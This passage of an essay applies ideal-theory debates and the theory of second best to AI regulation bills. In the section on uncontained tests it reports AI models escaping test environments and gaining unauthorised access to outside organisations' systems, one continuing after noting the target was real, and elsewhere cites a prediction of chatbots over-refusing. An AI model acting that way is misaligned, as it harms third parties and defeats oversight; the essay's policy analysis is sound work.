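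He also thinks that starting with an ideal makes reformers worse at designing institutions. The philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed that states should recognise a new state only if it respects human rights, did not usurp a legitimate state, and is at least minimally democratic. Wiens objects that Buchanan derived this rule from ideal principles and paid too little attention to whether governments would adopt it. Many governments buy oil from states that abuse human rights, and some of the most powerful commit such abuses themselves. This is a strong criticism of Buchanan's proposal but weaker evidence against starting with an ideal, because Buchanan could have kept his principles and studied the incentives as well. Wiens claims that the method draws attention away from such questions, but one case study cannot show how often that happens.

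### Regulators who learn too late

To see how the procedure would work for AI, suppose that an AI system breaks into another company's computers during a test, and the regulator learns of it from a newspaper four months later. Several similar cases come to light. We can call this a failure without a theory of the ideal regime, because faster reporting is clearly feasible. European data protection law, for example, generally requires companies to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

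The next step is to find out why the reports came late. Suppose investigators study 20 such cases. In 11, the company had not noticed what its system had done. In 6, the company knew but waited because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. In the other 3, the company reported promptly to a public office, but nobody there read the message. These numbers are invented, but a diagnosis like this can change how we rank the remedies.

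If the deadline in R runs from the day a company discovers an incident, the bill can speed up at most 6 of the 20 reports. A looks more promising because auditors might find the 11 incidents that companies missed, but they come only once a year, so they could still be many months late. L requires a licence before training starts, and it does nothing about later incidents unless the agency attaches further conditions. The diagnosis therefore supports a duty to monitor AI systems continuously and search the records for signs of trouble, which none of the three bills includes as drafted. The legislator could add this duty to R, along with money for someone to read the reports.

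Before she does, she should ask how companies would respond. A deadline that starts at discovery gives them a reason not to look for incidents. She might penalise a company for failing to report what it would have found with reasonable monitoring. Companies might then protect themselves by reporting every trivial malfunction, so the office would need to define a serious incident narrowly enough to keep the number of reports manageable.

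A rise in the number of reports would not show whether the amended bill is working, because it could mean that companies have become more honest or that their systems have become more dangerous. A better test would have auditors examine a random sample of company records, count the serious incidents that nobody reported, and measure how long companies took to report the others. If many incidents still go unreported after a year, the legislator can revise the monitoring duty.

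None of this requires an ideal AI regime, but it does require a standard for deciding whether faster warnings are worth the burden. The legislator also can't use the procedure to decide whether the only bill she has time to pass should address late reporting. Wiens accepts that identifying failures produces a list without fine distinctions of importance, and leaves the priorities to further debate.

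The procedure is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiens allows for this case, because his definition of a candidate for reform includes any arrangement that imposes an undue risk of a bad outcome. A legislator can therefore begin with the risk, but she has no past cases to diagnose. She has to rely on models, experiments and smaller accidents, and she will be less sure that she has found the right cause.

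### How the argument reached AI

Fazelpour and Lipton brought this debate to research on algorithmic fairness, which studies how to keep software from treating people unjustly when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. They describe much of this research as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers begin with an idea of a fair world, such as one in which an applicant's sex makes no difference. They use it to define a measure of how far a system departs from equality between groups, then adjust the system to reduce that departure.

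A system can score well on such a measure and still be unjust. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of each case. The judge treats all groups equally, but many of the prisoners have a legitimate complaint.

Their best example comes from earlier work by Lipton and colleagues, who used data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They studied a type of algorithm that must admit men and women at equal rates but may not consider an applicant's sex directly. The algorithm instead used an applicant's field of interest as a clue to their sex. It favoured people in fields that had historically attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised people in fields with more men, such as machine learning. This left women who wanted to study machine learning worse off, although that field was among those that most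 needed more women. The algorithm moved closer to equality overall by discouraging women from entering the fields where they were scarce.

A better ideal than equal admission rates might mention the separate fields, but to know that, the designers would first have had to learn how men and women came to choose different fields. Other researchers have proved that a system generally cannot satisfy several popular measures of fairness at once. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that a decision-maker who wants to reduce the distance from an ideal needs some further basis for deciding which gap matters most. This is Sen's point about distance, which in this case one can check by calculation.

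They suggest treating ideals as hypotheses, as Anderson does. A supporter of L could hypothesize that an agency with the power to refuse licences would stop dangerous training runs. Nobody can test the whole claim in advance, but officials could plant serious flaws in mock applications and see how many the agency's staff catch. If they catch very few, the supporter has a reason to revise either the bill or her ideal.

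In *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada 2020), the philosopher Daniel Estrada asks why researchers find ideals so attractive. He uses "ideal theory" as the philosopher Charles Mills did, to mean a habit of reasoning about idealised people and institutions that obscures the actual ones. Estrada thinks this habit helps researchers from different disciplines work together, because it is easier to agree that fairness is a virtue than to decide what it requires in a particular case. He thinks it also lets them avoid awkward questions about the technology companies that fund much of their field. He would prefer them to start with the people AI systems harm.

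Estrada offers these explanations without data on how researchers choose their topics. Even if he is right about their motives, an ideal adopted for a bad reason could still be useful. His essay also shows a risk in starting from present harms. He counts it as progress that AI ethics has largely got over what he calls an early obsession with superintelligence. Someone who worries mainly about an unprecedented catastrophe may see that as a reason to distrust a method that begins with visible victims. A reformer using the method can begin with a risk instead, but people may find it easier to start with harms they can already see.

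### Nirvana and unfair comparisons

*Nirvana AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang (2025), is the most direct attack on idealism in AI policy. It borrows an argument that the economist Harold Demsetz made in 1969. Demsetz objected to what he called the nirvana approach, in which people notice that reality falls short of an ideal and infer that reality is inefficient. He thought that people who reason this way make three characteristic mistakes, and Zhang finds all three in proposals for governing AI.

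Demsetz used the saying that the grass is always greener on the other side to name the mistake of assuming that an alternative must be better because the current arrangement has flaws. Zhang's example is the case for licences and audits. Supporters point out that AI companies want profits and may neglect safety, but this doesn't show that a government would do better, since officials may know less about the technology and react more slowly.

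The "free lunch" mistake is to overlook a remedy's drawbacks. Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which lists many kinds of unlawful output. He reads it as a demand for zero risk and predicts that companies will respond by making chatbots refuse so many requests that they become much less useful.

The third mistake is to suppose that "the people could be different". Some researchers have proposed that companies should have a legal duty to make their language models tell the truth. Zhang objects that this proposal compares the models with an imaginary world in which people never speak carelessly. He objects similarly to rules that require AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than people can explain their own.

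Some of these examples are less convincing than others. A careless claim may do more harm coming from a system with millions of users than from one person, so there can be good reasons to hold the system to a higher standard. Zhang also writes that under sufficient market forces companies will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This is too favorable to the market, because customers have little reason to punish a company for risks that fall mainly on other people. A supporter of L could accuse him of idealizing the option he prefers while judging the agency by its real defects.

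Zhang says he is criticising the reasoning behind such proposals, not any particular conclusion. His charge would count against ideals only if having an ideal caused people to make these mistakes. *Making Fair Comparisons in Political Theory* (Ingham and Wiens, 2025) provides a way to check this. It separates an arrangement (a set of rules or institutions) from its context, which includes people's motives and the available resources, and then describes three kinds of unfair comparison.

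A comparison is unclear when one of the options is too vague. One example is the proposal to give more political power to people who know more. No one can compare this with an actual democracy until its supporters say what test voters would have to pass, since a test on climate change and a test on economics would produce different electorates. "Competent licensing" is vague in the same way until someone says who would assess the applications and what they would look for.

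A comparison is mismatched when the arrangements operate in different contexts. Someone observes that arrangement *X* in context *C* is better than arrangement *Y* in context *D*, and concludes that *X* is better than *Y*. This doesn't follow, because the difference may come from the contexts. Suppose law L would provide 9 points of protection if everyone obeyed it and 6 with realistic compliance. Without any law, companies would provide 7 points if they kept all their voluntary promises, but in fact they provide 0. An advocate who compares L under full compliance with the present situation will credit it with 9 points. The fair figure is 6 under realistic conditions (6 − 0), or 2 if everyone behaves perfectly (9 − 7).

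Critics can be too quick to charge a comparison with mismatch. Ingham and Wiens discuss a critic who accused Rawls of assuming generous citizens in his preferred society and less generous ones under laissez-faire capitalism. They reply that Rawls held people's basic motives constant and let their behaviour vary with their institutions. Similarly, a supporter of L may assume that companies will hide dangerous results today and disclose them under L, provided the same desire for profit explains both. But if she assumes that companies want only profit while the officials who license them want only to protect the public, she must explain the difference.

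Lastly, a comparison is irrelevant when its context doesn't suit the question. Comparing two regimes under full compliance can hold conditions the same for both and still give a legislator little help in deciding which to adopt next year. Mills accused Rawls of this mistake because Rawls compared societies without a history of racial injustice. Ingham and Wiens think the charge fails, since Rawls was describing a long-term aim and allowed that his principles might not be the best ones to follow in worse conditions.

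Zhang's examples fit this scheme fairly well, and most of them don't depend on having an ideal. Someone who has never thought about the perfect AI regime can still compare greedy companies with an imaginary agency of wise officials. Someone with a detailed ideal can forecast what R, A and L would do under the same realistic conditions, including their costs, before consulting the ideal. Zhang's objection therefore applies to unfair comparisons, whether or not the person making them has an ideal.

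Even so, people who rely on an ideal regime have a particular reason to be careful, because they usually assume that everyone complies with it, while many people in their actual country don't comply. The ideal is better than the status quo partly because its rules are better and partly because people behave better, and a legislature can enact only the rules.

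## Whether an ideal regime adds information to a ranking

A legislator who compares her bills under the same realistic conditions may still want an ideal regime to help her decide how much extra burden to accept for better protection. Wiens argues that it can't. If he is right, an ideal is useless for ranking bills even when she makes no mistakes, because she would already have to know how much burden to accept before she could use the ideal correctly.

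### Trade-offs that suit the ideal

In Wiens's model, a theorist's ideal is the scenario she ranks highest among those that fit her favourable assumptions. The principles people live by in that scenario become her ideal theory, and they settle trade-offs such as how much freedom people should give up for equality.

So far the theorist has shown only that these trade-offs are best if her assumptions hold. Wiens points out that the right trade-off can depend on circumstances. Where social inequalities are vast, a government may be right to restrict certain freedoms heavily, but the same restrictions would be wrong in a society of rough equals. The theorist therefore has no reason yet to think that her ideal trade-offs suit the actual world, and she has to study that question directly. Once she has answered it, she can rank the feasible options. She could then check whether her ideal principles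 give the same ranking, but Wiens considers this step pointless.

Suppose the legislator is choosing between R, the reporting bill, and A, the audit bill, and judges them on two criteria. Verification is how well outsiders can check what developers claim, and low burden is how little the bill costs developers and the public. R scores 2 for verification and 8 for low burden, while A scores 7 and 4. She multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. (All these numbers are invented, and they replace the earlier scores.)

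| Circumstances | Weight on verification | Weight on low burden | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers always comply | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Developers are in a race | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

In her ideal world, developers tell the truth, so checking on them matters little and a weight of 0.2 is reasonable, which puts R first. In her actual country, developers are racing one another and have reasons to hide bad results. She considers how often they would hide them and how much harm that would cause, and settles on a weight of 0.7, which puts A first. If she had used the ideal weights, she would have passed the wrong bill. Even if those weights had been right for her country, she could have found that out only by considering the same questions.

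The legislator's weights can depend on how often developers lie without her underlying values changing. She may want the same thing in both worlds, such as preventing disasters at a reasonable cost, and give verification more weight where more developers lie because it prevents more disasters there. Her weights are a working rule that follows from this deeper standard together with the facts. For a similar reason, Wiens concludes in *Against Ideal Guidance* that social scientists should help to choose principles, whereas the traditional division of labour brings them in only afterwards, to work out how to put the principles into practice. Someone who knows how often companies conceal test results can help the legislator set her weights.

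Wiens's claim that only direct inquiry can show whether the ideal trade-offs fit seems slightly too strong. R and A tie when verification has a weight of 4/9 (about 0.44), so the legislator only needs to know whether the right weight is above or below that. Suppose she had decided that verification deserves a weight of 0.5 even when developers are honest, because auditors catch honest mistakes. If dishonesty can only make verification more important, she can conclude that A beats R in the actual world too, without working out the actual weight.

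But this shortcut works only if the ideal weight is above the weight at which the options tie. If the ideal weight is 0.2, she learns only that the right weight is at least 0.2, which doesn't settle the ranking. She also doesn't need a picture of agencies or treaties to use the shortcut, only a judgement about one imaginary circumstance.

### Rawls's principle in an open economy

In the earlier article, Wiens tests the idea on Rawls's difference principle, which says that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Rawls assumed a society closed to the rest of the world, whose citizens have a sense of justice. Wiens supposes that in some societies like this, the poorest do best when the richest have 20 to 30 times as much as they do. He then supposes that capital can move abroad easily while workers can't, and that the rich threaten to take their investments elsewhere unless the government lowers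 their taxes. In these conditions, the poorest do best when the richest have 125 to 150 times as much.

Wiens compares two societies in this position, using ratios that are restated here as incomes. In the first, the poorest receive 10,000 a year and the richest 1.3 million. The second limits inequality more strictly, so the poorest receive 9,000 and the richest 450,000. Both protect the same liberties and opportunities, so the first ranks higher under the difference principle. Wiens thinks the second fits Rawls's values better, because the first gives in to a threat from the rich in return for a small gain to the poor. He calls ideal principles "point solutions" because they express people's values well in one set of circumstances but may express them badly in another.

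Some readers will disagree about the two societies. A tenth of a poor family's income is a lot, and someone could reasonably think it matters more than standing up to the rich. For that reader, the difference principle still holds. But she had to look at the new circumstances to find that out, which is enough for Wiens's general point. Similarly, a legislator designing licences for training AI models might work out the right balance between safety and burden for companies that cannot leave the country, and then have to work it out again for companies that can.

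### Erman and Möller's objections

The political theorists Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised this article in *Is Ideal Theory Useless for Non-Ideal Theory?* (2022). Much of their criticism concerns ideals as long-term goals. Wiens had argued that people cannot know whether an ideal is the right goal until they have identified the best feasible world, and that they then no longer need the ideal. Erman and Möller reply that this is trivially true, because someone who already has the principles for the best feasible world needs no others. But they argue that she cannot find that world without some theory of what makes a world good. In their view, she could start with ideal principles and then ask whether people could live by them, given where they are now.

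They also distinguish the content of an ideal theory, which is what its principles prescribe, from the process of arriving at it. They think both can be informative. The content can describe a long-term goal. The process includes analysing the basic values and how those values relate. They think this reasoning is often the best guide to handling bad circumstances. For example, they think Rawls's reasoning about how to balance freedom and equality can help people judge which of two actual situations is fairer.

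Wiens calls the criticisms "largely correct", describes his old model as obscure and clumsy in places, and regrets not clearly separating content from process. But he still defends a narrower conclusion, that the content of an ideal is redundant both for ranking feasible options and for choosing a long-term goal. He can do so because the theory that Erman and Möller say people need is an evaluative standard, and the legislator already had one when she picked her ideal.

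Starting with an ideal regime and checking that it is feasible does not show that it is the safest feasible option. Suppose someone imagines the best regime in which everyone complies, assuming today's methods for testing AI models, and finds that her country could achieve it. Another feasible future, in which some companies cheat but researchers have invented much better tests, may be safer. To find out, she would have to compare her ideal with the other feasible futures, and she could identify the best one from that comparison without using the ideal as a standard.

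This reply is convincing about what the right goal is, but less so about what people should do when they can't find it. Wiens doubts that people can identify the best feasible world, and he treats this difficulty as another reason not to let a distant ideal guide reform. A defender could conclude instead that people who can't survey every feasible future have to start with some picture of a good one. Wiens accepts that people might do best by aiming at an ideal even if it isn't the right final goal, but he asks for an argument that compares the likely consequences of aiming at it with those of aiming at something else. Someone who only has to rank R and A has an easier task, because she can compare two bills without surveying every future.

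Wiens's conclusion covers only the finished principles, so it does not refute Erman and Möller's point about the process. If they are right, a legislator who tries to design an ideal regime may learn about her values by doing so, even if she later discards the design.

### A check on the standard

Wiens also gives the finished ideal a small role in ranking, because it can constrain the rule people use for the actual world. If a theorist accepted her ideal because she ranked the favourable scenarios in a certain way, her rule for worse circumstances should not rank those scenarios differently.

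Suppose a colleague proposes that verification should always have a weight of 0.7. In the world of honest developers, his rule ranks A above R. The legislator is confident that R would be the better bill there, so she must either reject the rule or change her mind about R. She rejects the rule and concludes that the weight should depend on how developers behave.

This test excludes some rules, but many will pass it. Two that pass might both give verification a weight of 0.2 in the ideal world, where developers are honest, but when developers are racing, one might give it 0.3 and the other 0.7. R then beats A by 6.2 to 4.9 under the first rule, and A beats R by 6.1 to 3.8 under the second, so her choice between A and R depends on a weight that the ideal world doesn't determine.

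Someone testing the rule can also use a case that isn't ideal, such as a country where every developer lies or an industry she knows well. Her judgements about the industry may be more reliable than those about a world nobody has seen. Wiens also cites Mills's warning that someone who lets an ideal guide her inquiry into worse conditions may carry over its unrealistic assumptions.

### Saying what "oversight" and "safe" mean

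Wiens (2024) doubts that theorists can even justify calling one imagined society the ideal. In *The Best and the Rest*, the draft of a book that Oxford University Press published in 2025 as *From the Best to the Rest*, he argues that the reasoning theorists use to pick an ideal tends to support a rival with conflicting features just as well. For example, a theorist who starts by picturing a society that follows Rawls's principles can use that picture to argue for those principles, but she could argue in the same way for maximising average welfare if she started with a society that does so.

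Wiens leaves open the possibility that some ideals avoid this problem, but he argues that theorists have a substantial burden of proof and can't meet it with their usual methods. If he is right, the legislator's colleague who imagined an international agency and the one who imagined courts and insurers each have to explain why their picture deserves special attention before using it to rank regulations.

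Wiens is much more positive about using such pictures to clarify concepts. According to his summary of the published book, models of idealistic societies can't provide normative guidance, but they can help people interpret the concepts they use to explain and evaluate politics.

One of his examples is Rousseau's principle that laws should reflect a vision of the common good that every citizen shares. Rousseau also describes an assembly where all citizens vote, without parties, on whether a law serves the common good. Picturing this assembly helps a reader see how people might share a vision as impartial citizens even when their personal interests conflict, which otherwise sounds impossible. She understands the principle better, but she can still reject it or find the society unattractive.

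The method works quite well on "meaningful human oversight", a phrase that could appear in any of the three bills. Imagine a laboratory where an AI system does research and a human reviewer must approve each important action before it takes effect. She receives ten requests a day and has half an hour for each. She understands the work, can see everything the system has done, and can refuse a request without harming her career. Most people would probably call this meaningful oversight.

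If the reviewer receives 600 requests in an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. She still approves every action, but it is hard to call the oversight meaningful. The oversight also falls short if she has plenty of time but sees only a summary that the system wrote, or if her manager routinely overrules her refusals. Human approval of every action is therefore not enough. Meaningful oversight seems to depend on whether she would notice a dangerous action and could stop it. Inspectors could test this by slipping 50 dangerous requests in among the ordinary ones. A reviewer who stopped only 3 would satisfy a law that required human approval, but not one that required meaningful oversight.

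The choice of definition also affects which evidence is relevant. Wiens imagines people discussing whether democracy hinders economic growth, using "democracy" to mean that citizens govern themselves collectively. A political scientist then cites studies that count any country with competitive elections as democratic. Those studies may not be about democracy in the group's sense. Similarly, a study might find that human approval hardly slows companies down because reviewers approve everything within a minute. The legislator could not use it to estimate how much effective oversight would slow companies down.

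"Safe" can mean that no serious harm has occurred, or that none would occur even if someone tried to cause it. Imagine two countries where no AI system has ever caused serious harm. In one, companies have built systems that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but nobody has tried to misuse them. In the other, people have tried many times and the companies' controls have always stopped them. Both countries are safe in the first sense, but only the one with tested controls has much claim to be safe in the second. A bill that requires developers to show that their models are safe should specify which meaning it uses, because a company can satisfy the first with a clean record but needs to test its controls against attack to satisfy the second.

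This exercise doesn't settle how much safety is enough. A legislator who chooses the second meaning still has to decide how determined an attacker the controls must withstand and how much risk to accept. Both decisions depend on her evaluative standard and on facts about attackers.

### When the legislator is unsure of her standard

So far the legislator has been able to state her weights. Many people can't, and they seem to be the ones an ideal is most likely to help. In *Against Ideal Guidance*, Wiens accepts that people develop principles by working from both a standard and their convictions about particular cases, and that they revise the standard when the two conflict. He claims that the standard explains why the principles are justified, even if someone discovers the principles first.

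For example, the legislator may feel sure that no acceptable regime would let a company train a system that its own engineers expect to kill millions of people. She can treat this conviction as evidence about her standard, even though it sounds like part of an ideal regime. She evidently ranks regimes that permit such training below at least some feasible ones that forbid it, and she can know this without deciding which regime is best.

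If she is unsure only about the weights, she can compare the bills directly. A scores 5 points better than R on verification and 4 points worse on burden, so she has to decide whether that is a good trade while developers are racing. Imagining a world without races doesn't make this hard question any easier.

But if she is unsure what a criterion means, her scores may be wrong too. Suppose she gave A a 7 for verification because auditors would check every document a company showed them. She then imagines a perfect audit, in which the auditors would find any result the company had tried to hide. She realises that she wanted verification to do this, and that auditors who visit once a year and see only what the company shows them would rarely find hidden results. She lowers A's score to 3 and leaves R's at 2. With the weights for a race, A now scores 3.3 and R still scores 3.8, so R comes first.

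Here an idealised model changed the ranking. That is compatible with Wiens's argument, because the person doing the ranking used the model to find out what she was scoring, not to set her weights. The model also covered only a single audit, which is much easier to describe than a whole regime, and she might have reached the same view by reading about a company that deceived its auditors. She can probably do without an idealised model where she has plenty of failures to study. She has few for a catastrophe that has never happened, and imagining a safeguard that works perfectly may then be one of the easier ways to find out what she wants from it.

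## Whether a regime closer to the ideal is safer

Someone who has described a whole ideal regime can rank proposals by counting how many of its features each one contains. This method doesn't require weighting the features or much forecasting, so it would suit a busy legislature. But it works only if proposals with more of the ideal's features are safer than proposals with fewer.

### Counting features

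Suppose the ideal regime has three features. T is mandatory testing, which requires developers to find out before releasing a model whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems. C is contained test environments, which have no connection to the internet or to other people's computers. D is incident disclosure, a duty to tell a public office and other developers when something goes wrong. The table gives the expected harm under each combination, using invented numbers.

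| Features in force | Number of features | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| T | 1 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 9 |
| T and C | 2 | 5 |
| T and D | 2 | 10 |
| C and D | 2 | 8 |
| T, C and D | 3 | 3 |

The full regime is the safest. But T and D together, two of its three features, do worse than C alone and no better than no rules. This is because testing whether a model can break into computers gives it an opportunity to do so, and without C those computers may belong to strangers. In this example, the damage from badly contained tests slightly outweighs the benefit of what developers learn from them. With C in place, developers still get that benefit, and the tests do little damage.

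Even here, counting features usually gives the right ranking. In 22 pairs of combinations, one has more features than the other, and in 18 of these the one with more features is safer. The three wrong rankings and the one tie all involve a combination with T but not C. Counting is a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing about how the rules work, but it would mislead her wherever one rule depends on another.

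### Tests that reached other people's computers

Something like testing without containment happened in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company gave its models computer security exercises and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside firm that helped run the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three outside organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

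No law required these tests. Anthropic describes them as its regular practice and a critical step in releasing models safely. The case shows that testing for dangerous abilities can harm outsiders when containment fails, but not that mandatory testing would increase harm overall. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and the company's account doesn't measure how much harm the tests prevented. A legal duty to test might increase harm by making developers with less experience run such tests, or reduce it if the law also set rules on containment.

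Poor containment was also only part of the cause. One model continued after writing in its reasoning that the target was real, while another stopped. The company warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

Disclosure helped reveal the problem. Anthropic began its review after a rival, OpenAI, announced that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The announcement did not contain anyone's tests, but it gave Anthropic a reason to check.

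### The theory of second best

Economists found a similar problem with ideals in the 1950s. They knew that perfectly competitive markets would be efficient, in the sense that nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that bringing a real market closer to perfect competition doesn't always make it more efficient. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) separates their mathematics from its use in economics, which makes it easier to apply to other subjects.

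In the model, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ measure the features of an arrangement, such as the quantities of *n* goods. The function *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is the arrangement's value, which people want to make as large as possible. The equation *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0 expresses the limits on what they can have together, such as a fixed budget. *F*ᵢ is the rate at which value rises as *x*ᵢ increases slightly, and *G*ᵢ is the rate at which that increase uses up the budget. At the best point,

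*F*ᵢ/*F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ/*G*ₙ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.

The left side is how much of feature *n* people would be willing to give up for a little more of feature *i*. The right side is how much they must give up to get it. If the two differed, people could gain by trading some of one feature for the other, so these equations are the optimum conditions.

Now suppose that something prevents people from meeting the condition for feature 1. Lipsey and Lancaster represent this as an added constraint,

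*F*₁/*F*ₙ = *k* × *G*₁/*G*ₙ, where *k* is a number other than 1.

The best arrangement that satisfies the added constraint has to meet new conditions, which one can write as

*F*ᵢ/*F*ₙ = (β*G*ᵢ + μ*H*ᵢ)/(β*G*ₙ + μ*H*ₙ).

Here β measures how much value depends on the original limit, and μ measures how much it depends on the added constraint. *H*ᵢ measures how a small increase in *x*ᵢ changes the gap between the two sides of the added constraint. If μ were zero, the added constraint would not reduce value, and the old conditions would still hold. Otherwise the new conditions usually differ from the old ones, even for features not named in the constraint. In Lipsey and Lancaster's words, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

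Suppose an agency has 9 million a year to spend on testing, containment and disclosure. Each unit costs a million, and the agency buys *t* units of testing, *c* of containment and *d* of disclosure, so *t* + *c* + *d* = 9. Protection is *t* × *c* × *d*, so each is useless without the other two. The best plan is to buy 3 units of each. Then a statute forces the agency to buy twice as much testing as containment. The agency could still keep part of the ideal balance by buying as much disclosure as testing or as containment.

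| Plan | *t* | *c* | *d* | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| *t* = 2*c*, with *d* equal to *t* | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 23.3 |
| *t* = 2*c*, with *d* equal to *c* | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 22.8 |
| *t* = 2*c*, best available | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The agency does best if it keeps neither of the remaining equalities, although it could keep either one.

The earlier table about T, C and D makes a looser point, because its features are either present or absent. It resembles Sen's remark about mixing wines, or the political theorist Robert Goodin's example of a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. The buyer may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford shares two features with his ideal. Wiens points out that Lipsey and Lancaster proved something less obvious. In their model, small changes in the features change the value only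 slightly, so people naturally expect that they should stay as near the ideal as possible.

### What the theorem leaves open

Lipsey and Lancaster also stated their result more loosely, writing that people reach the second best "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) notes that they proved only that keeping the other conditions is not necessarily best, so approximating the ideal can still succeed. Later economists identified special cases, known as separability conditions, in which the remaining optimum conditions stay desirable, roughly because the parts of the problem don't affect one another. These cases are rare in an economy with thousands of products, but they may be less rare among a dozen AI rules.

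Wiens also points out that the theorem applies when one of the conditions an ideal theorist derived from her background assumptions goes unmet, whatever the cause. Many philosophers have wrongly thought that it applies as soon as one of the assumptions themselves fails, for instance because people don't comply with the rules. If developers cheat, that alone doesn't trigger the theorem, though it may well be the reason why some part of the ideal regime is missing.

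Wiens thinks the theorem is a poor general objection to using an ideal as a long-term target, because nobody has shown that ideals will always remain out of reach. It is a better objection to the view that we should get as close to the ideal as we can even if we never reach it. It applies more directly to ranking partial bills by their closeness to the ideal, since a partial bill leaves something out by definition.

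In his later paper, Wiens argues that surprising departures from the ideal arise when people can't achieve the right balance between two features, and that other obstacles call for the adjustments one would expect. The agency example supports this. If containment doubles in price, the agency should buy 1.5 units of it instead of 3, and still buy 3 units each of testing and disclosure. If a shortage of engineers limits containment to 2 units, the agency should divide the remaining money equally between testing and disclosure, buying 3.5 units of each. This keeps the ideal balance between those two. Under the statute, the agency also bought 2 units of containment, but the best plan there had 4 units of testing and 3 of disclosure. So to adjust her plan sensibly, a legislator needs to know what kind of obstacle she faces as well as how far she is from the ideal.

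The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the theorem concerns ratios, so the best available arrangement can still match the ideal on some features, as when disclosure stays at 3 under the statute. He also suggests that getting closer to the ideal may always be best if closeness is measured in things that are good in themselves, provided that these contribute to value separately and that more of each is always better. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify measuring closeness by counting features, since hardly anyone values testing for its own sake. A legislator who measured closeness in lives saved and freedoms kept, and decided how much each should count, would be applying her evaluative standard.

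*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, is more dismissive, arguing that the theory is useful for blackboard demonstrations but can't advance the analysis of public issues. The theorem doesn't show which bill to pass, but a blackboard demonstration is enough to refute the claim that a regime with more of the ideal's features must be better.

### From policies to principles

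Goodin and others thought the theorem applied only to policies and institutions, which are means to an end, and not to people's principles. Wiens disagrees, because the proof doesn't require *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to be quantities of goods. They could measure how much freedom, equality and security a society has. *F* would then be the society's overall value, and *G* would express the limits on having all three at once. The optimum conditions become what Wiens calls ratio principles, which set the ideal balance between two values. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and security, the ideal balance between freedom and equality may no longer be best.

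His worked example doesn't quite show this. He defines value as *e* × *f* × *s*, where *e* is equality, *f* is freedom and *s* is security, and sets the limit at *f* + *e*²*s*² = 1. The ideal ratio principles are then *f*/*s* = 2*se*² and *f*/*e* = 2*es*². But both reduce to *f* = 2*e*²*s*², so a society that breaks one also breaks the other and has no principle left to keep. This doesn't affect the general claim, which rests on Lipsey and Lancaster's proof. The agency example also illustrates the claim if *t*, *c* and *d* stand for three values instead of three kinds of spending.

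Suppose the legislator has worked out how an ideal regime would balance safety, privacy and scientific openness. If competition between countries forces her to accept less openness relative to safety than she would like, the ideal balance between safety and privacy may no longer be right. This gives her another reason to check ideal trade-offs before applying them to the actual world.

### Which AI rules depend on each other

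Barrett treats second best as one instance of what he calls combinatorial complexity, in which the effect of two institutional features together is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, generous welfare programmes might make a society more just, and so might open borders, but adopting both could stretch the programmes beyond what the society can afford. In the table of expected harm, T alone adds 1 and C alone subtracts 1. Together they reduce harm from 10 to 5, whereas it would stay at 10 if their effects added up.

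One way to tell whether a legislature can judge a rule on its own is to check whether the other rules could turn it from helpful to harmful. In the example, D reduces harm by 1 or 2 whatever other rules are in force. C also always reduces harm, by 1 to 7. T reduces harm by 4 or 5 if C is in force but increases it by 1 if C is not.

A law protecting employees who report dangers probably does some good even without audits and licences, although it does more if the regulator can act on what they report. Rules requiring audits and incident reports may uncover some of the same problems, so whichever passes second would add less than it would alone, but it would rarely do harm.

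In other cases, the effect of one measure can depend on which others are in place. Stricter liability may make companies more cautious, and a duty to report incidents may give everyone earlier warning. But if courts can use the reports against the companies that file them, stricter liability may lead companies to report less. A licensing agency that keeps copies of powerful models for inspection gives thieves another place to steal them from, so whether licensing improves safety may depend on how well the agency protects its computers.

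These interactions can change a ranking. If there are no rules yet, D is better than T, because harm would be 9 rather than 11. If C is already law, T is better, because harm would be 5 rather than 8. To rank T and D correctly, the legislator has to know whether tests are contained, but she doesn't need to know anything else about the ideal regime. She could also put T and C in the same bill, which would be safer than any other pair.

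A description of the ideal regime that listed containment next to testing might have reminded her of containment, but it wouldn't have shown that testing depends on containment while disclosure hardly depends on either.

People who fix problems one at a time face the same difficulty. A committee might notice that developers keep missing dangerous abilities in their models and respond by requiring tests, which in the example raises harm from 10 to 11. Barrett argues that problem solving would be the perfect approach if reforms didn't interact or affect later reforms, but they do. The procedure Wiens took from engineering helps here, because a designer who asks how mandatory tests could go wrong would probably think of tests that escape. The procedure is less likely to reveal that a liability law from one committee will weaken a reporting law from another.

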